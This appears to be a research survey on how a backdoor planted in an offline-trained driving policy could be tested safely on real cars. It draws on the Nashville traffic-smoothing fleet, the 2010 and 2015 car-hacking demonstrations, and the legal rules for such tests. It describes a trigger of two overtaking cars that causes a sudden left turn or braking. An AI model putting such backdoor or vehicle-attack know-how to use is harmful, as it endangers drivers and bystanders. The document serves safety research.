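Road tests usually rely on a safety driver for protection. Whether one could correct a sudden left turn in time can be estimated using the example of a car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane, with 0.9 metres between each side of the car and the edge of the lane. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used this lane width to test production cars with driver assistance on a closed track.

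For the strength of the turn, a reasonable starting point is the sideways acceleration of 3 metres per second squared that ISO's *Intelligent transport systems*, a standard for lane-keeping systems, lists as a limit. If the car reaches that acceleration at once, the time until it touches the line is

$$t=\sqrt{\frac{2d}{a}}=\sqrt{\frac{2\times 0.9}{3}}\approx 0.8\ \text{seconds}$$

where $d$ is the distance to the line and $a$ the sideways acceleration. The company comma.ai, which develops Openpilot, gives a similar figure in *Safety*, a page of its documentation. Under the limits that Openpilot follows, a car needs 0.9 seconds of maximum steering to move one metre sideways.

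The estimate depends on how sharply the car turns. If the acceleration builds up only as fast as the ISO standard allows, the car takes about 1.1 seconds to reach the line. But an attacker has no reason to stay within a comfort limit, and MetaDrive's default tyre friction of 0.9 would in principle allow an acceleration of almost 9 metres per second squared, which reduces the time to about 0.45 seconds.

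The driver has to act well before the car reaches the line, because the car keeps drifting while the driver steers back. If the driver corrects as hard as the car turned, the total sideways movement is $a t^2$, where $t$ is now the driver's delay. At 3 metres per second squared, the car stays in its lane only if the driver starts correcting within 0.55 seconds.

Trained test drivers are slower than that on average. Dixit and colleagues found that drivers for Google and Mercedes-Benz averaged about 0.83 seconds to take control after an alert. With that delay, the car would move about 2.1 metres sideways and end up 1.2 metres over the line. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2026), Liang, Calvert and van Lint calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 cases at four manufacturers, a delay that would put the car three metres over the line and across most of the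 next lane. They note that takeover times have a long tail of slow responses, so the average understates the risk.

Those times are measured from an alert, but a backdoor gives no alert, so the driver would first have to notice the turn. A driver in a planned test would, however, expect the manoeuvre and could keep both hands on the wheel. The experienced drivers in the track tests by Li and colleagues took between 0.48 and 1.83 seconds to respond to warnings about obstacles ahead. The fastest of these responses would barely keep the car in its lane, and a test should not depend on the driver's best reaction.

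A similar failure has happened without an attacker. In April 2022, a self-driving TuSimple truck veered left on a highway in Tucson, Arizona, with a safety driver and an engineer on board. The Wall Street Journal's *Self-Driving Truck Accident Draws Attention to Safety at TuSimple* (2022) reported that the truck had carried out a steering command two and a half minutes old. The safety driver took over, but the truck still hit a concrete barrier. According to the company's account in Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Looks into TuSimple Accident* (2022), the contact scuffed a tyre and damaged a radar unit. Nobody was hurt. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University told The Wall Street Journal that the system should never have allowed such a sharp turn at 65 mph.

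A limit on steering would make a backdoor test safer too. Openpilot, for instance, restricts how quickly it can change the car's path, so that an attentive driver has time to react. But the test would then measure the backdoor and the limiter together, and the car might stay in its lane even if the policy had commanded a violent turn.

Leaving the lane is also less dangerous on an empty track than on a road. When the cars tested by Li and colleagues drifted out of their lane in a curve at 120 km/h, the site had enough room that the drivers did not intervene. A wide track could likewise make the left turn survivable. The people in the two attacking cars would still be nearby, although the policy was trained to begin the target action only when another vehicle was more than 10 metres away.

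### Testing the attack in safer parts

A team could begin by testing the trigger without letting the car carry out the target action. Two cars would overtake a third that carried the sensors and the backdoored policy, with humans driving all three. The policy would process the sensor readings but not control the car. If its steering command jumped to the left, the team would know that real traffic and real sensors can activate the backdoor. The test would be about as risky as ordinary overtaking.

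*Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) has already run a simpler test of this kind on a backdoored lane detector. The study photographed real traffic cones at four closed-road sites, by day and night, and gave the detector 100 of the images. The attack succeeded on 57% of those images, a lower rate than in simulation.

Such a test is open-loop, so it can't show how long the turn would last. Once the car begins to turn, its distances to surrounding vehicles change, and the pattern that activated the backdoor may disappear. In MetaDrive, the turn usually lasted long enough to ruin the drive, but the simulator supplied perfect measurements throughout.

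To test the whole attack safely, the team could train the policy with a harmless target action, such as slowing gently by 5 mph when the two cars pass. The car could then carry out the action itself, and the experiment would cover every step from the attacking cars' movements to the victim's response. Some drivers slow down a little when others overtake, so the team would have to run a clean policy through the same manoeuvre to check that the backdoor caused the slowdown.

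Testing the attack with a gentle, harmless action could make it look weaker or stronger than it is. Even the two dangerous actions gave different results in simulation. When Chen and colleagues smoothed out abrupt changes in the recorded actions before training, as a defence, the failure rate for sudden braking fell from 100% to between 21% and 31%, but the rate for the left turn stayed at 100%. A steering limiter or an automatic collision-avoidance system could do the reverse, blocking a violent swerve but letting a mild slowdown through.

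Researchers may be able to test sudden braking directly, without a substitute action. On a straight, otherwise empty track with nothing behind the victim, it resembles an ordinary emergency stop, and the attacking cars would already be pulling away. Such a test could show that a backdoor planted in training data can make a full-size car perform one of the attacker's actual target actions. It would not reproduce the rear-end collision that makes sudden braking dangerous in traffic, or test the left turn.

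Low speed is another way to make a swerve harmless. *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2024) reports 180 tests with a small robot that drove at 1 km/h in an indoor model of a road. The robot left its lane, but tyre grip and a driver's reaction time have little influence on the outcome at that speed. Testing the left turn at road speed would require an unmanned victim car, like the vehicles Han and colleagues used, and a way to drive the two attacking cars with nobody in them.

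## What it takes to run a learned policy in production cars: the Nashville highway experiment

To test a backdoor on a road, a team first needs a car that runs a learned policy. In November 2022, about 100 production cars ran experimental speed controllers on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, and most of them used a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The experiment was meant to smooth rush-hour traffic, not to test an attack. The engineers documented their work in detail, so it gives a fair idea of what Chen and colleagues would have had to do for a road test.

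The CIRCLES Consortium, a group of universities that worked with Nissan, Toyota, GM and the Tennessee Department of Transportation, ran the experiment, according to Vanderbilt University's *World’s largest open-track traffic experiment being conducted in Nashville Nov. 14–18* (2022). In dense traffic, a small slowdown grows as each driver brakes harder than the one ahead, until cars further back stop for no visible reason. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017) describes an earlier experiment in which one controlled car damped these stop-and-go waves among 21 to 22 cars on a 260-metre circular track. CIRCLES wanted to do the same on a motorway and improve energy efficiency there by at least 10%, according to *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025).

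The controllers set only the car's speed, and a human steered and supervised throughout, so this was driver assistance. Accounts of the fleet differ slightly. INFORMS (2023) lists Nissan Rogues, Toyota RAV4s and Cadillac XT5s, while *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes 100 Nissan Rogues running the learned policy. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) describes another controller, which was designed by hand rather than learned and ran on a single car.

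### Training in a simulator built from recorded drives

The engineers began by driving an instrumented car along 14.5 kilometres of I-24. They recorded its speed and acceleration, the gap to the car ahead and that car's speed. They then built a fast, single-lane simulator around these recordings. A lead car replayed a recorded drive, the learning car followed it, and 24 simulated human drivers followed the learning car. A standard car-following formula controlled the simulated drivers, and the engineers set it so that they amplified slowdowns as real drivers do.

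The policy learned through Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that lets a policy drive, scores the result and adjusts the policy in small steps. In the version that reached the road, the reward at each moment was

$$r_t = 1 - c_1a_t^2 - c_2(v_t-v_t^{*})^2 - \frac{c_3}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}E_t^i - c_4\,I_t$$

where $a_t$ is the car's acceleration, $v_t$ its speed, and $v_t^{*}$ the speed suggested by a central server that used live traffic data. $E_t^i$ is the fuel that car $i$ is burning, summed over the controlled car and those behind it. $I_t$ is 1 if the gap to the car ahead is too small or too large and 0 otherwise, and the constants $c_1$ to $c_4$ set the weight of each term.

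The policy went through five versions. The first penalized only the controlled car's fuel use and acceleration, and the simulated cars crashed because crashing ended the penalties. The second added a penalty for bad gaps between cars, but the cars still crashed, and most of the resulting policies used more fuel than human drivers. The crashes stopped only with the third version, which penalized the fuel use of the whole line of cars and looked further ahead.

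The policy learned from its own driving in a simulator, where the recordings supplied the traffic. None of the controllers that Jang and colleagues describe was trained by offline RL.

### Reaching the car's controls

A production car has no standard socket that lets a researcher control it. *Enabling Mixed Autonomy Traffic Control* (Nice, Bunting and colleagues, 2023) explains that the wiring and message formats of the internal network vary with the make, model, year and even trim level. The team spent several hundred hours designing a cable to connect to the network, and several hundred more making about 100 copies by hand.

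The cable led to a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, which ran the policy. A custom circuit board translated between the computer and the car. On the Nissans, the board also imitated the cruise control buttons, so the car responded as if the driver had changed the setting. Other makes allowed different kinds of control. The journal article *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)* (2025) reports that some cars accepted direct requests for torque or acceleration.

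*Designing, simulating, and performing the 100-AV field test for the CIRCLES consortium* (Ameli, McQuade and colleagues, 2024) describes the installation. Workers had to lift out the centre console to reach the wiring, and disconnect the battery before working near an airbag. One person took about five hours to equip the first car, and at that rate 100 cars would take 500 hours. Installation took weeks. Afterwards, teams removed all the equipment in two days so that the cars could go back to the manufacturers in factory condition.

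Nice and colleagues put the cost of the equipment at under 3% of a car's retail price, which would be less than $900 on a $30,000 car, compared with roughly $250,000 for a self-driving research vehicle. It cost so little because the team used the sensors, brakes and cruise control that the cars already had. The figure is therefore a poor guide to the cost of a system that uses a learned policy to steer or that detects traffic on all sides.

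### What the policy was allowed to command

Early designs let the policy choose the car's acceleration. The final design let it change only two cruise-control settings, the maximum speed and the following gap, which could be roughly 1.2, 1.5 or 2 seconds. This gave the policy less control, but it worked on nearly 100 cars instead of a few, and it left the manufacturer's system to keep the car from hitting the one ahead.

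After complaints from test drivers about comfort, the engineers also limited how far the speed setting could depart from the car's current speed. If $a$ is the speed the neural network asks for and $\bar v$ the car's average speed over the last second, both in mph, the setting $s$ that reached the car was

$$s=\min\bigl(73,\ \max\bigl(20,\ \min(\bar v+5,\ \max(\bar v-15,\ a))\bigr)\bigr)$$

When the car was traveling at a steady 50 mph, the cruise control's speed setting always stayed between 35 and 55 mph, whatever the network's output. The lower limit fell as the car slowed, but never below 20 mph, so the policy could not set a speed of zero. When traffic ahead stopped, the manufacturer's cruise control brought the car to a halt.

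The software had two further safeguards. If the experimental controller crashed or the car lost its connection, the car went back to its standard cruise control. Staff at headquarters could also withdraw a car's permission to run the experimental controller while it was on the road. The driver switched the system on and off just like ordinary cruise control.

Before the test week, the team converted the trained network into a format that the cars' software could run and checked that it gave the same outputs for the same inputs. Controller designers could log in to bench computers that played back recorded sensor data. This open-loop test could catch software errors but couldn't show how the car would drive. The team then did test drives on I-24 with a laptop connected to the car. They had already run a learned policy there in four cars in 2021.

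### Drivers and a week of faults

Planning took three years and included managing the traffic the test itself would create, since 100 cars looping along the same few miles would have to turn around somewhere. The first plan would have sent about 176 extra cars an hour through a traffic light where 355 vehicles normally turned left in the busiest hour. Ameli and colleagues feared the resulting queue would disrupt traffic, so the planners split the fleet between two routes and checked the result in a traffic simulation.

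The consortium also needed drivers. Of the 702 people who answered its announcement, it cleared 308 and trained 170, enough to keep 100 on the road while others rested. Each driver completed a practice lap. Staff arrived at five in the morning to check licences, give a safety briefing and hand out keys, and eight of them worked only on guiding cars through the car park.

Faults appeared as soon as the policy ran in real traffic. On Monday, more than 80 Nissans ran only their standard cruise control while five ran the learned policy. The speed planner returned only default values, and the speed setting jumped to 59 mph while a car was standing still. The final limits would have cut that command to 20 mph if it had passed through them. Bad weather kept the main fleet off the road on Tuesday.

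More than 80 Nissans ran the policy on Wednesday. The system was meant to work only in the westbound lanes, but in some places it mistook eastbound for westbound. An earlier version could also get the direction wrong when a car stopped in a jam, because small GPS errors made the car seem to be moving the wrong way. The speed-planning server was offline for about ten minutes on Wednesday, and on Thursday it was slow or didn't respond. The engineers fixed it overnight, and on Friday 100 cars ran without a recorded fault.

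These faults all came from the software and communications around the neural network, not from the network itself. Researchers who work only in a simulator don't have to build those parts. Nice and colleagues acknowledge that several technical failures in the field had never appeared during development, and write that the adaptability built into their systems saved them.

### A harmless effect that was hard to measure

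Over the five days, the fleet drove 22,752 miles in 1,022 hours. At most 58 cars were driving towards Nashville under experimental control at once, because the others were turning round, driving back or changing drivers. On Friday, controlled cars made up an estimated 2.0% to 2.7% of the traffic.

I-24 was a rare place to study the effect of the controlled cars, since 276 cameras on roadside poles tracked every vehicle along 4.2 miles of the road. They recorded about three million vehicle paths that week. Jang and colleagues still could not measure directly how much fuel the experiment saved, because nobody knows how Friday's traffic would have behaved without the controlled cars. Traffic varies too much from day to day for a simple comparison, and the weather was bad on Tuesday, the day without the fleet.

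The researchers instead compared vehicles at different distances behind a controlled car. Those close behind varied less in speed and burned less fuel per second. This is consistent with the policy smoothing traffic, but these vehicles also drove more slowly, and a slower car can burn less fuel per second without using less per mile. brainai-pro's *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of a blog post by the Berkeley researchers, reports savings of 15% to 20% around the controlled cars, but that figure has the same problem. In simulation, where the team could run the same traffic with and without the policy, fuel economy improved by about 9% in a congested scenario with 4% of the cars under control.

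The effect of an attack would be easier to detect. Testers can see in a single run whether a car swerves when two others overtake it, and they can repeat the manoeuvre without the trigger. The Nashville team needed 100 cars because it was looking for a small change in the behaviour of thousands of drivers.

### What offline training would add

The Nashville policy crashed many times in a simulator before anyone put it in a car. The crashes did no damage, and the designers learned from them that the reward was wrong. An offline-RL policy does no driving during training, so a similar mistake might not show up until it first drives.

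Many offline methods learn an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$. They update it from each recorded step with a rule of this kind:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

Here $r$ is the recorded reward, $\gamma$ the discount factor and $s'$ the situation that followed. The maximum causes a problem because it covers every action the car could take next, including ones that no recorded driver took. If nobody in the data braked hard on an empty road at 70 mph, the value of doing so is a guess. If that guess is too high, the rule selects it and passes the error back to earlier situations. A policy that learned while driving would try the action, receive a poor reward and correct the estimate.

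Engineers can reduce the problem by keeping the policy close to what the recorded drivers did. For Nashville that would have been a serious handicap, because human drivers create the waves that the policy was supposed to remove. Letting the policy explore on a real road isn't a solution either, because a car that brakes hard to learn whether it helps endangers the people behind it.

Small errors can also accumulate. A policy that drifts slightly from the recorded drives soon meets situations they don't contain, where its next error is likely to be larger. Jang and colleagues write that cars trained by imitation learning, in which a policy copies recorded actions, may wander off the road or fail to keep a safe distance as a result. Their remedy, for an imitation-learning controller they considered but did not deploy, was to run the policy in simulation and get the right action from an expert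 controller whenever the policy reached an unfamiliar situation. Purely offline training can't use this remedy because it requires the policy to drive.

Nor is it easy to judge the finished policy from the recordings alone. One standard method reweights each recorded drive by how much more, or less, likely the new policy would have been to produce it:

$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

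where $\pi$ is the new policy and $\mu$ the recorded driver's way of choosing actions. At ten decisions a second, ten seconds of driving contain 100 factors. If the new policy is just 10% more likely than the driver to choose each recorded action, the weight is $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800. If it is 10% less likely each time, the weight is about 0.00003. A few drives then decide the whole estimate. Drives in which the new policy would have done something the human never did contribute nothing, and for safety those are the ones that matter most.

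A team can still test an offline policy in a simulator after training, as Chen and colleagues did. Replaying recordings worked well enough in Nashville because a driver hardly reacts to the car behind. A policy that steers is harder to test this way because real drivers brake or swerve when a car cuts across a lane, and recorded drivers can't respond. The simulator then needs a model of how people react, and a policy that looks safe may be safe only when drivers react as the model predicts.

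More data would cover more situations. Manufacturers collect it from millions of cars, but Nice and colleagues note that the companies keep it private for competitive and regulatory reasons. A university group training a driving policy offline would have much less data.

### Building a car for an attack test

A backdoor test would need only one victim car and two attacking cars, so it could do without most of the drivers, car-park staff and route planning. At the rate of the first Nashville installation, equipping three cars would take about 15 hours. However, the cable, the simulator, the policy and the search for faults take nearly as much work for one car as for 100. CIRCLES released its platform as open source, which would save a later team some of that effort if it used a supported car model and needed to control only speed.

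The backdoor with the overtaking cars causes a sudden left turn, which requires access to the steering, and the Nashville policy controlled only speed. The policy also could not have detected the trigger, two cars drawing level on either side, because its only inputs were the car's own motion and settings, advice from the server, and whether there was a vehicle within about 80 metres ahead. Chen and colleagues' policy received distances to vehicles all around it, and a team would have to add sensors and perception software to supply them.

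A team could avoid the steering problem by planting a simpler backdoor in a Nashville-style car, one meant to make the policy brake to a halt when a vehicle appears ahead. At most, the policy could keep lowering the cruise-control setting until it reached 20 mph. The manufacturer's system would decide how hard to brake, and the driver could switch the controller off. An onlooker would see the car slow down for no good reason rather than make an emergency stop in traffic.

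As with a steering limiter, the test would measure the backdoor and the limits together. Removing the limits would bring back the danger they prevent, and nobody could responsibly put that car on the road. The team could record both the network's output before the limits and the command that reached the car. Comparing the two would show whether the trigger had failed or the limits had blocked the target action. It would still not show how the manoeuvre would have continued without the limits.

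## Taking control of a moving car: the 2010 airstrip tests and the 2015 highway test

Two teams of security researchers have made moving production cars behave dangerously by sending commands through the car's internal network while a human drove. Neither attack involved a learned policy or a backdoor. In 2010 a university team disabled a car's brakes on a disused runway. In 2015 two researchers made a Jeep lose power on a public highway, in traffic, while a journalist was driving it.

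### From the bench to the runway

Karl Koscher, Yoshi Kohno and colleagues at the University of Washington worked with Stefan Savage's group at the University of California San Diego on *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* (2010). According to UC San Diego's *Computer Scientists Win Test of Time Award* (2020), the project grew out of a conversation about an advertisement for OnStar, General Motors' in-car communication service, and the team bought two cars to study.

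A modern car has dozens of small computers on its internal network, including one for the brakes and one for the engine. The researchers wanted to know what an attacker with access to this network could make the car do. They first tested parts on a laboratory bench, then sent commands to a complete car raised on jack stands. Finally, they drove on the runway of a decommissioned airport at up to 40 mph.

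Only the driver sat in the test car. A laptop beside the driver was plugged into the car's diagnostic port, and a colleague in a second car alongside controlled the laptop over a wireless link. The team sent a command, waited for the driver to describe the effect by walkie-talkie, then sent another command to cancel it. The driver could pull a cord to unplug the laptop if something went wrong, but never needed to. The team had checked beforehand that the car would return to normal within a few seconds of the laptop being unplugged.

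The commands sounded the horn, stopped the engine and kept it from restarting. One command released the brakes, and the driver could not slow the car however hard he pressed the pedal. He knew this was coming and still found it frightening. Another command locked the brakes unevenly, which Koscher and colleagues thought could be dangerous at higher speeds.

Most commands worked as they had on the jack stands, but the brake commands did not. On the stands, the front wheels spun while the rear wheels stood still, which made the brake computer behave illogically. The team couldn't fully work out what the brake commands did until all four wheels were on the ground. Above 5 mph, the brake computer also required an unlocking step before it would accept brake commands. The team would therefore have understood the most dangerous function poorly if it had tested only a stationary car. Runway time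 was limited, so the team repeated only some of its attacks there.

### A Jeep in highway traffic

Critics replied that an attacker who could plug a laptop into a car could just as easily cut a cable. A year later, Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues at the same universities accepted in *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces* that the need for physical access had "justifiably been viewed as unrealistic". They looked for ways to break in from outside the car and found several, including one through its built-in phone connection.

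Charlie Miller, a security engineer at Twitter, and Chris Valasek, of the consultancy IOActive, met the same objection. They had taken control of a Ford and a Toyota with laptops wired to the cars, and Toyota responded that it was focused on preventing wireless attacks. *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) explains that they then chose a 2014 Jeep Cherokee because its radio was connected to both of the car's internal networks and because it fitted their budget. They found a way to reach the radio over the mobile phone network, and to reach the rest of the car through the radio.

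For a *Wired* article published on 21 July 2015, the journalist Andy Greenberg drove the Jeep on a highway in St. Louis at 70 mph while Miller and Valasek operated it from miles away. KPBS's *The Ghost In The Car May Be A Hacker* (2015) quotes Greenberg's account. The vents blew cold air, the radio played at full volume, and washer fluid covered the windscreen. Then the accelerator stopped working. The Jeep lost half its speed, then slowed to a crawl on a long overpass with no shoulder, as cars queued behind it and an articulated lorry approached. Greenberg let it roll down an exit ramp and regained control by restarting it.

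Greenberg had agreed to take part but didn't know what the researchers would do. He wrote that they disabled the transmission and that the engine's revs climbed while the Jeep slowed, so the engine was evidently still running, although several reports say the researchers shut it off.

They did not interfere with the brakes or steering on the highway, so Greenberg could steer and brake throughout. The Christian Science Monitor's *Jeep hackers* (2015) reports Miller's explanation that they had kept "all the really dangerous things" for a parking lot. But their paper shows that they had little choice. The commands they used to disable the brakes, stop the engine and take over the steering relied on a diagnostic mode intended for mechanics, which most of the car's computers cannot enter above 5 to 10 mph. An attacker would have had to fake the car's speed to get round this limit.

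### The argument over other road users

Greenberg had agreed to the risk, but the people in the cars behind had not. Kashmir Hill, a journalist at Fusion, called the test "a really, really dumb stunt" that put bystanders' lives at risk. Hackett (2015), in *Wired Jeep hack*, accepted that carmakers were selling badly protected cars but thought the test could have been done in a deserted parking lot or on a test track. One angry viewer apparently called the police.

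The security consultant Robert Graham defended the pair in Errata Security's *Infosec's inability to quantify risk* (2015). Graham argued, without giving figures, that cars often lose power on highways and few of them cause accidents, so the added risk was small compared with the benefit of the research. One reader objected that cars at the roadside may have flat tyres or empty tanks, so they are weak evidence of how often cars lose power at speed.

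A rough calculation helps to show what the risk depended on. Suppose a lorry at 70 mph comes up behind a Jeep crawling at 10 mph. If the lorry driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the distance needed to avoid a collision is

$$d = v\,t+\frac{v^2}{2a}=26.8\times1.5+\frac{26.8^2}{2\times4}\approx130\ \text{metres}$$

where $v$ is the difference in speed, $t$ the reaction time and $a$ the braking rate. On a straight road in daylight, most drivers can see that far, which supports Graham's view that a crash was unlikely. But every driver who arrived had to be paying attention, and the researchers could not stop the traffic or warn it. They didn't know that the stretch had no shoulder, either.

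Even Graham thought they had gone too far. Graham wrote that renting a track for a few hours would have cost less than the journalist's plane ticket. Cost therefore does not explain why they used a public road. The day after the article appeared, PBS News Hour asked Greenberg whether using the freeway had been the smartest idea, and Greenberg answered, "In retrospect, maybe not." Greenberg said that all three might have chosen a closed course if they had known how the test would go, but still thought it was important to show how frightening the attack could be.

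Miller and Valasek conceded less, saying they had tried the attack on themselves first and had picked an effect that looked dramatic "but wasn't actually dangerous". They also argued that a closed site wouldn't have worked, because the television programme *60 Minutes* had already shown a reporter unable to stop a hacked car in a parking lot, and nobody had cared.

### What moved the manufacturer

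Fiat Chrysler announced a recall of about 1.4 million vehicles on 24 July, three days after the *Wired* article. It was the first recall by any carmaker over a cybersecurity problem, according to UC San Diego's *Five Years On, Car Hacking Research Still Triggering Alarms* (2015). Valasek said there would have been no recall without the article.

The company and the researchers each published a chronology. FCA US (2015), Fiat Chrysler's American arm, submitted its version to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Together they give this sequence:

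| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2014 | A security test by an outside firm alerts Fiat Chrysler to an open connection on its radios |
| July 2014 | The company starts building 2015 models with a fix |
| October 2014 | Miller and Valasek report a vulnerable service on the radio |
| March 2015 | They report that they can send commands to the rest of the car, and announce a conference talk for August |
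| May 2015 | They report that the service is open to the mobile network, not just Wi-Fi |
| 14–16 July 2015 | The company approves a software update for existing cars, tells NHTSA about it and releases it |
| 21 July 2015 | *Wired* publishes its article, and NHTSA asks for a recall |
| 22–24 July 2015 | The mobile operator Sprint blocks the long-range route, and the company recalls the cars |

The company had privately known about the open connection for 18 months before it offered existing owners a fix. Owners had to install the update from a memory stick or visit a dealer. The company's notice did not tell them that hackers had wirelessly controlled functions of a Jeep (Fortune, 2015).

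The recall changed how many cars received the fix. FCA US mailed the software to owners, and its *Recall Quarterly Report* (2017) lists 1,397,612 of 1,416,832 vehicles (98.6%) as remedied. Nobody knows how many owners would have installed the original update, but Hackett reasonably worried that many would not.

It is harder to show that the highway drive caused the recall. The update came out five days before the article. NHTSA already knew about the problem when the article appeared, and its *ODI Resume* (2015) records that it received the researchers' report the day before, on 20 July. NHTSA requested the recall on the day of publication, which suggests that publicity mattered, but the same document cites both the public demonstration and the written report. Fiat Chrysler never accepted that the cars had a legal defect, and said it was acting out of caution and in cooperation with the regulator.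 *Jeep Hack* (Matthews, 2015) cites a USA Today report that the company had acted under government pressure.

Miller said the pair's routine was to tell a company about a flaw, announce a conference talk and arrange for a story to appear. The carmaker had known about the August talk since March, so expected publicity may also have prompted the July update. This supports the case for publicity in general, but it doesn't show that the story had to involve a test on a public road.

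General Motors' slow fix is the best evidence against staying quiet. The 2010 team told the company and federal regulators about its findings but didn't name the car in public. University of Washington's *UW CSE's and UCSD's original car hack "far ahead of its time"* (2015) says that General Motors took five years to fix millions of vehicles. According to Softpedia, the company tried and failed to block the attack through the phone network in 2011, then updated the cars in early 2015. Koscher, who had supported the quiet approach, came to believe that researchers should go public.

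But General Motors and Fiat Chrysler differed in more than publicity. Savage told *Wired*, as quoted in Techdirt's *It Only Took GM Five Years To Patch Dangerous Vulnerability*, that carmakers in 2010 lacked the means to update their software as computer companies routinely did. Naming the car then might have exposed millions of drivers to an attack that nobody could quickly prevent. By July 2015, General Motors could repair a flaw in its OnStar phone app in two days. emptywheel's *Another Reason GM May Have Come Around to CISA* (2015) suggests that a wave of industry recalls over other faults may have made the company more attentive.

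UC San Diego credits the 2010 tests with effects that recall figures don't include: new security standards, government programmes and a lasting change in carmakers' priorities. It made that assessment when announcing an award to the team, ten years after the paper, and didn't separate the influence of the 2010 tests from that of the 2015 Jeep test.

The *60 Minutes* broadcast is also not a fair test of what a demonstration on a closed site could achieve. It aired in February 2015 and, according to Fox News' *Is OnStar still susceptible to remote hack attacks*, showed the University of Washington's attack on OnStar. General Motors was updating those cars at about that time, so a second public outcry could have achieved less. The Jeep story named the manufacturer, described an attack that worked over the mobile network and was to be followed by a technical paper. A film of the same Jeep losing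 power on a test track could have done all of this. Nobody tried that, so Valasek's claim that only a highway would have worked is still a guess. The highway test was certain to endanger other drivers more than a track test would have.

The drive led to no known attacks. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2016), which closed the regulator's inquiry, reviewed 30 complaints and field reports from owners who suspected hacking, 26 of them made after the article. It found no confirmed case.

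### Why a brake command is easier to test than a sticker

The runway tests are a good model for testing commands sent to a car's controls. Once the team knew which command released the brakes, and under what conditions, it could produce the effect whenever it chose. The conditions vary between models. Miller and Valasek could make a Toyota brake by flooding its network with false messages, but the Jeep detected the conflicting messages and switched off its collision prevention. But these conditions are fixed in each car's software, and a few trials are enough to find them.

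An attack on perception may work on one approach and fail on the next, because the light, the angle and the timing of each camera frame have changed. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, for example, one stop-sign attack succeeded in 20% or 50% of runs, depending on the tracker's settings. If an attack succeeds with probability $p$, the number of independent runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once is

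$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

which comes to 14 runs at 20% and five at 50%. Measuring the success rate takes far more. To pin it down to within about ten percentage points, a team needs roughly

$$n\approx\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{0.1^2}$$

or 62 runs at 20% and 96 at 50%. That covers a single speed in a single kind of weather and light. Repeating 62 runs for each of the 45 combinations that Shen and colleagues simulated would take 2,790 drives.

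A demonstration like the 2015 highway test needed to work only once to show that an attack was possible. Showing that an attack on perception is harmless takes many trials, because even if the car stops correctly ten times out of ten, the attack's true success rate could be as high as 26%.

Each run is also harder to make safe. Koscher and colleagues chose when to disable the brakes and could restore them with another command. With an altered stop sign, the safety driver doesn't know the attack has worked until the car fails to brake. If the driver waits until the last point at which the car could stop, and then takes the test drivers' average of 0.83 seconds to respond, a car at 30 mph travels another 11 metres before it starts to slow, so it stops well past the line. The driver could brake earlier, but then nobody would learn whether the car would have stopped by itself. The test therefore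 needs a junction that can be kept clear of cross traffic for dozens of runs.

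## The laws and ethics rules that govern such tests

A team that could keep a junction clear for dozens of runs would still have to comply with copyright law, computer-misuse law, traffic law and its own university's rules. No single permit covers all of these, and few of the rules mention attacks on driving systems. An exemption in US copyright law deals most directly with this kind of research.

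A car's software is a copyrighted work, and manufacturers put digital locks on it. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998, generally makes it illegal to break such a lock, even on a car the researcher owns. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the head of the US Copyright Office. In October 2015, three months after the Jeep test, the Librarian granted an exemption for good-faith security research on several kinds of devices, including motor vehicles.

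### The copyright exemption, from 2015 to 2026

The digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) had asked for a vehicle exemption before the Jeep test. EFF (2015) argued that section 1201 cast "a legal cloud" over research that could find dangerous errors in cars.

General Motors, John Deere and three industry associations were among the opponents. According to the Federal Register (2015), the US government's official journal, opponents argued that the Act's permanent exceptions were enough, that manufacturers often authorised independent research, and that criminals could use the findings. The Department of Transportation worried that researchers might not understand how their work could affect a car's safety, or how hard it can be to fix cars already on the road.

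The Register of Copyrights concluded that the research was probably lawful fair use of the software and that the locks had hindered it. But she made two concessions to the other agencies. The exemption would not take effect for a year, and researchers had to work in a "controlled environment" designed to avoid harm. In SC Magazine's *LOC allows auto hacking, Congress reaction uncertain*, the Jeep researcher Chris Valasek objected that attackers would not wait a year.

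In 2018 researchers asked the Copyright Office to remove six restrictions, including the harm condition. The Federal Register (2018) records that the Justice Department's computer-crime section would not have objected to dropping that condition. The Copyright Office removed only the word "controlled", which researchers had found ambiguous. The security company Rapid7 (2018) explained that the change made "live" tests easier but that "Killing a car on a highway is still no-go".

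Until the next revision, in 2021, researchers lost the exemption if they broke a lock in a way that violated any other law, so an alleged computer-misuse offence could also lead to a copyright claim. Under the new wording, which Rapid7 (2021) printed, a researcher can keep the exemption and still be liable under another law.

No one opposed renewing the exemption in 2024, according to the Federal Register (2024), but the Copyright Office rejected a separate request to cover research into the trustworthiness of AI systems. The Office's Suzy Wilson said this research was "not within the scope of 1201" and that the refusal was not a judgement on its value, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

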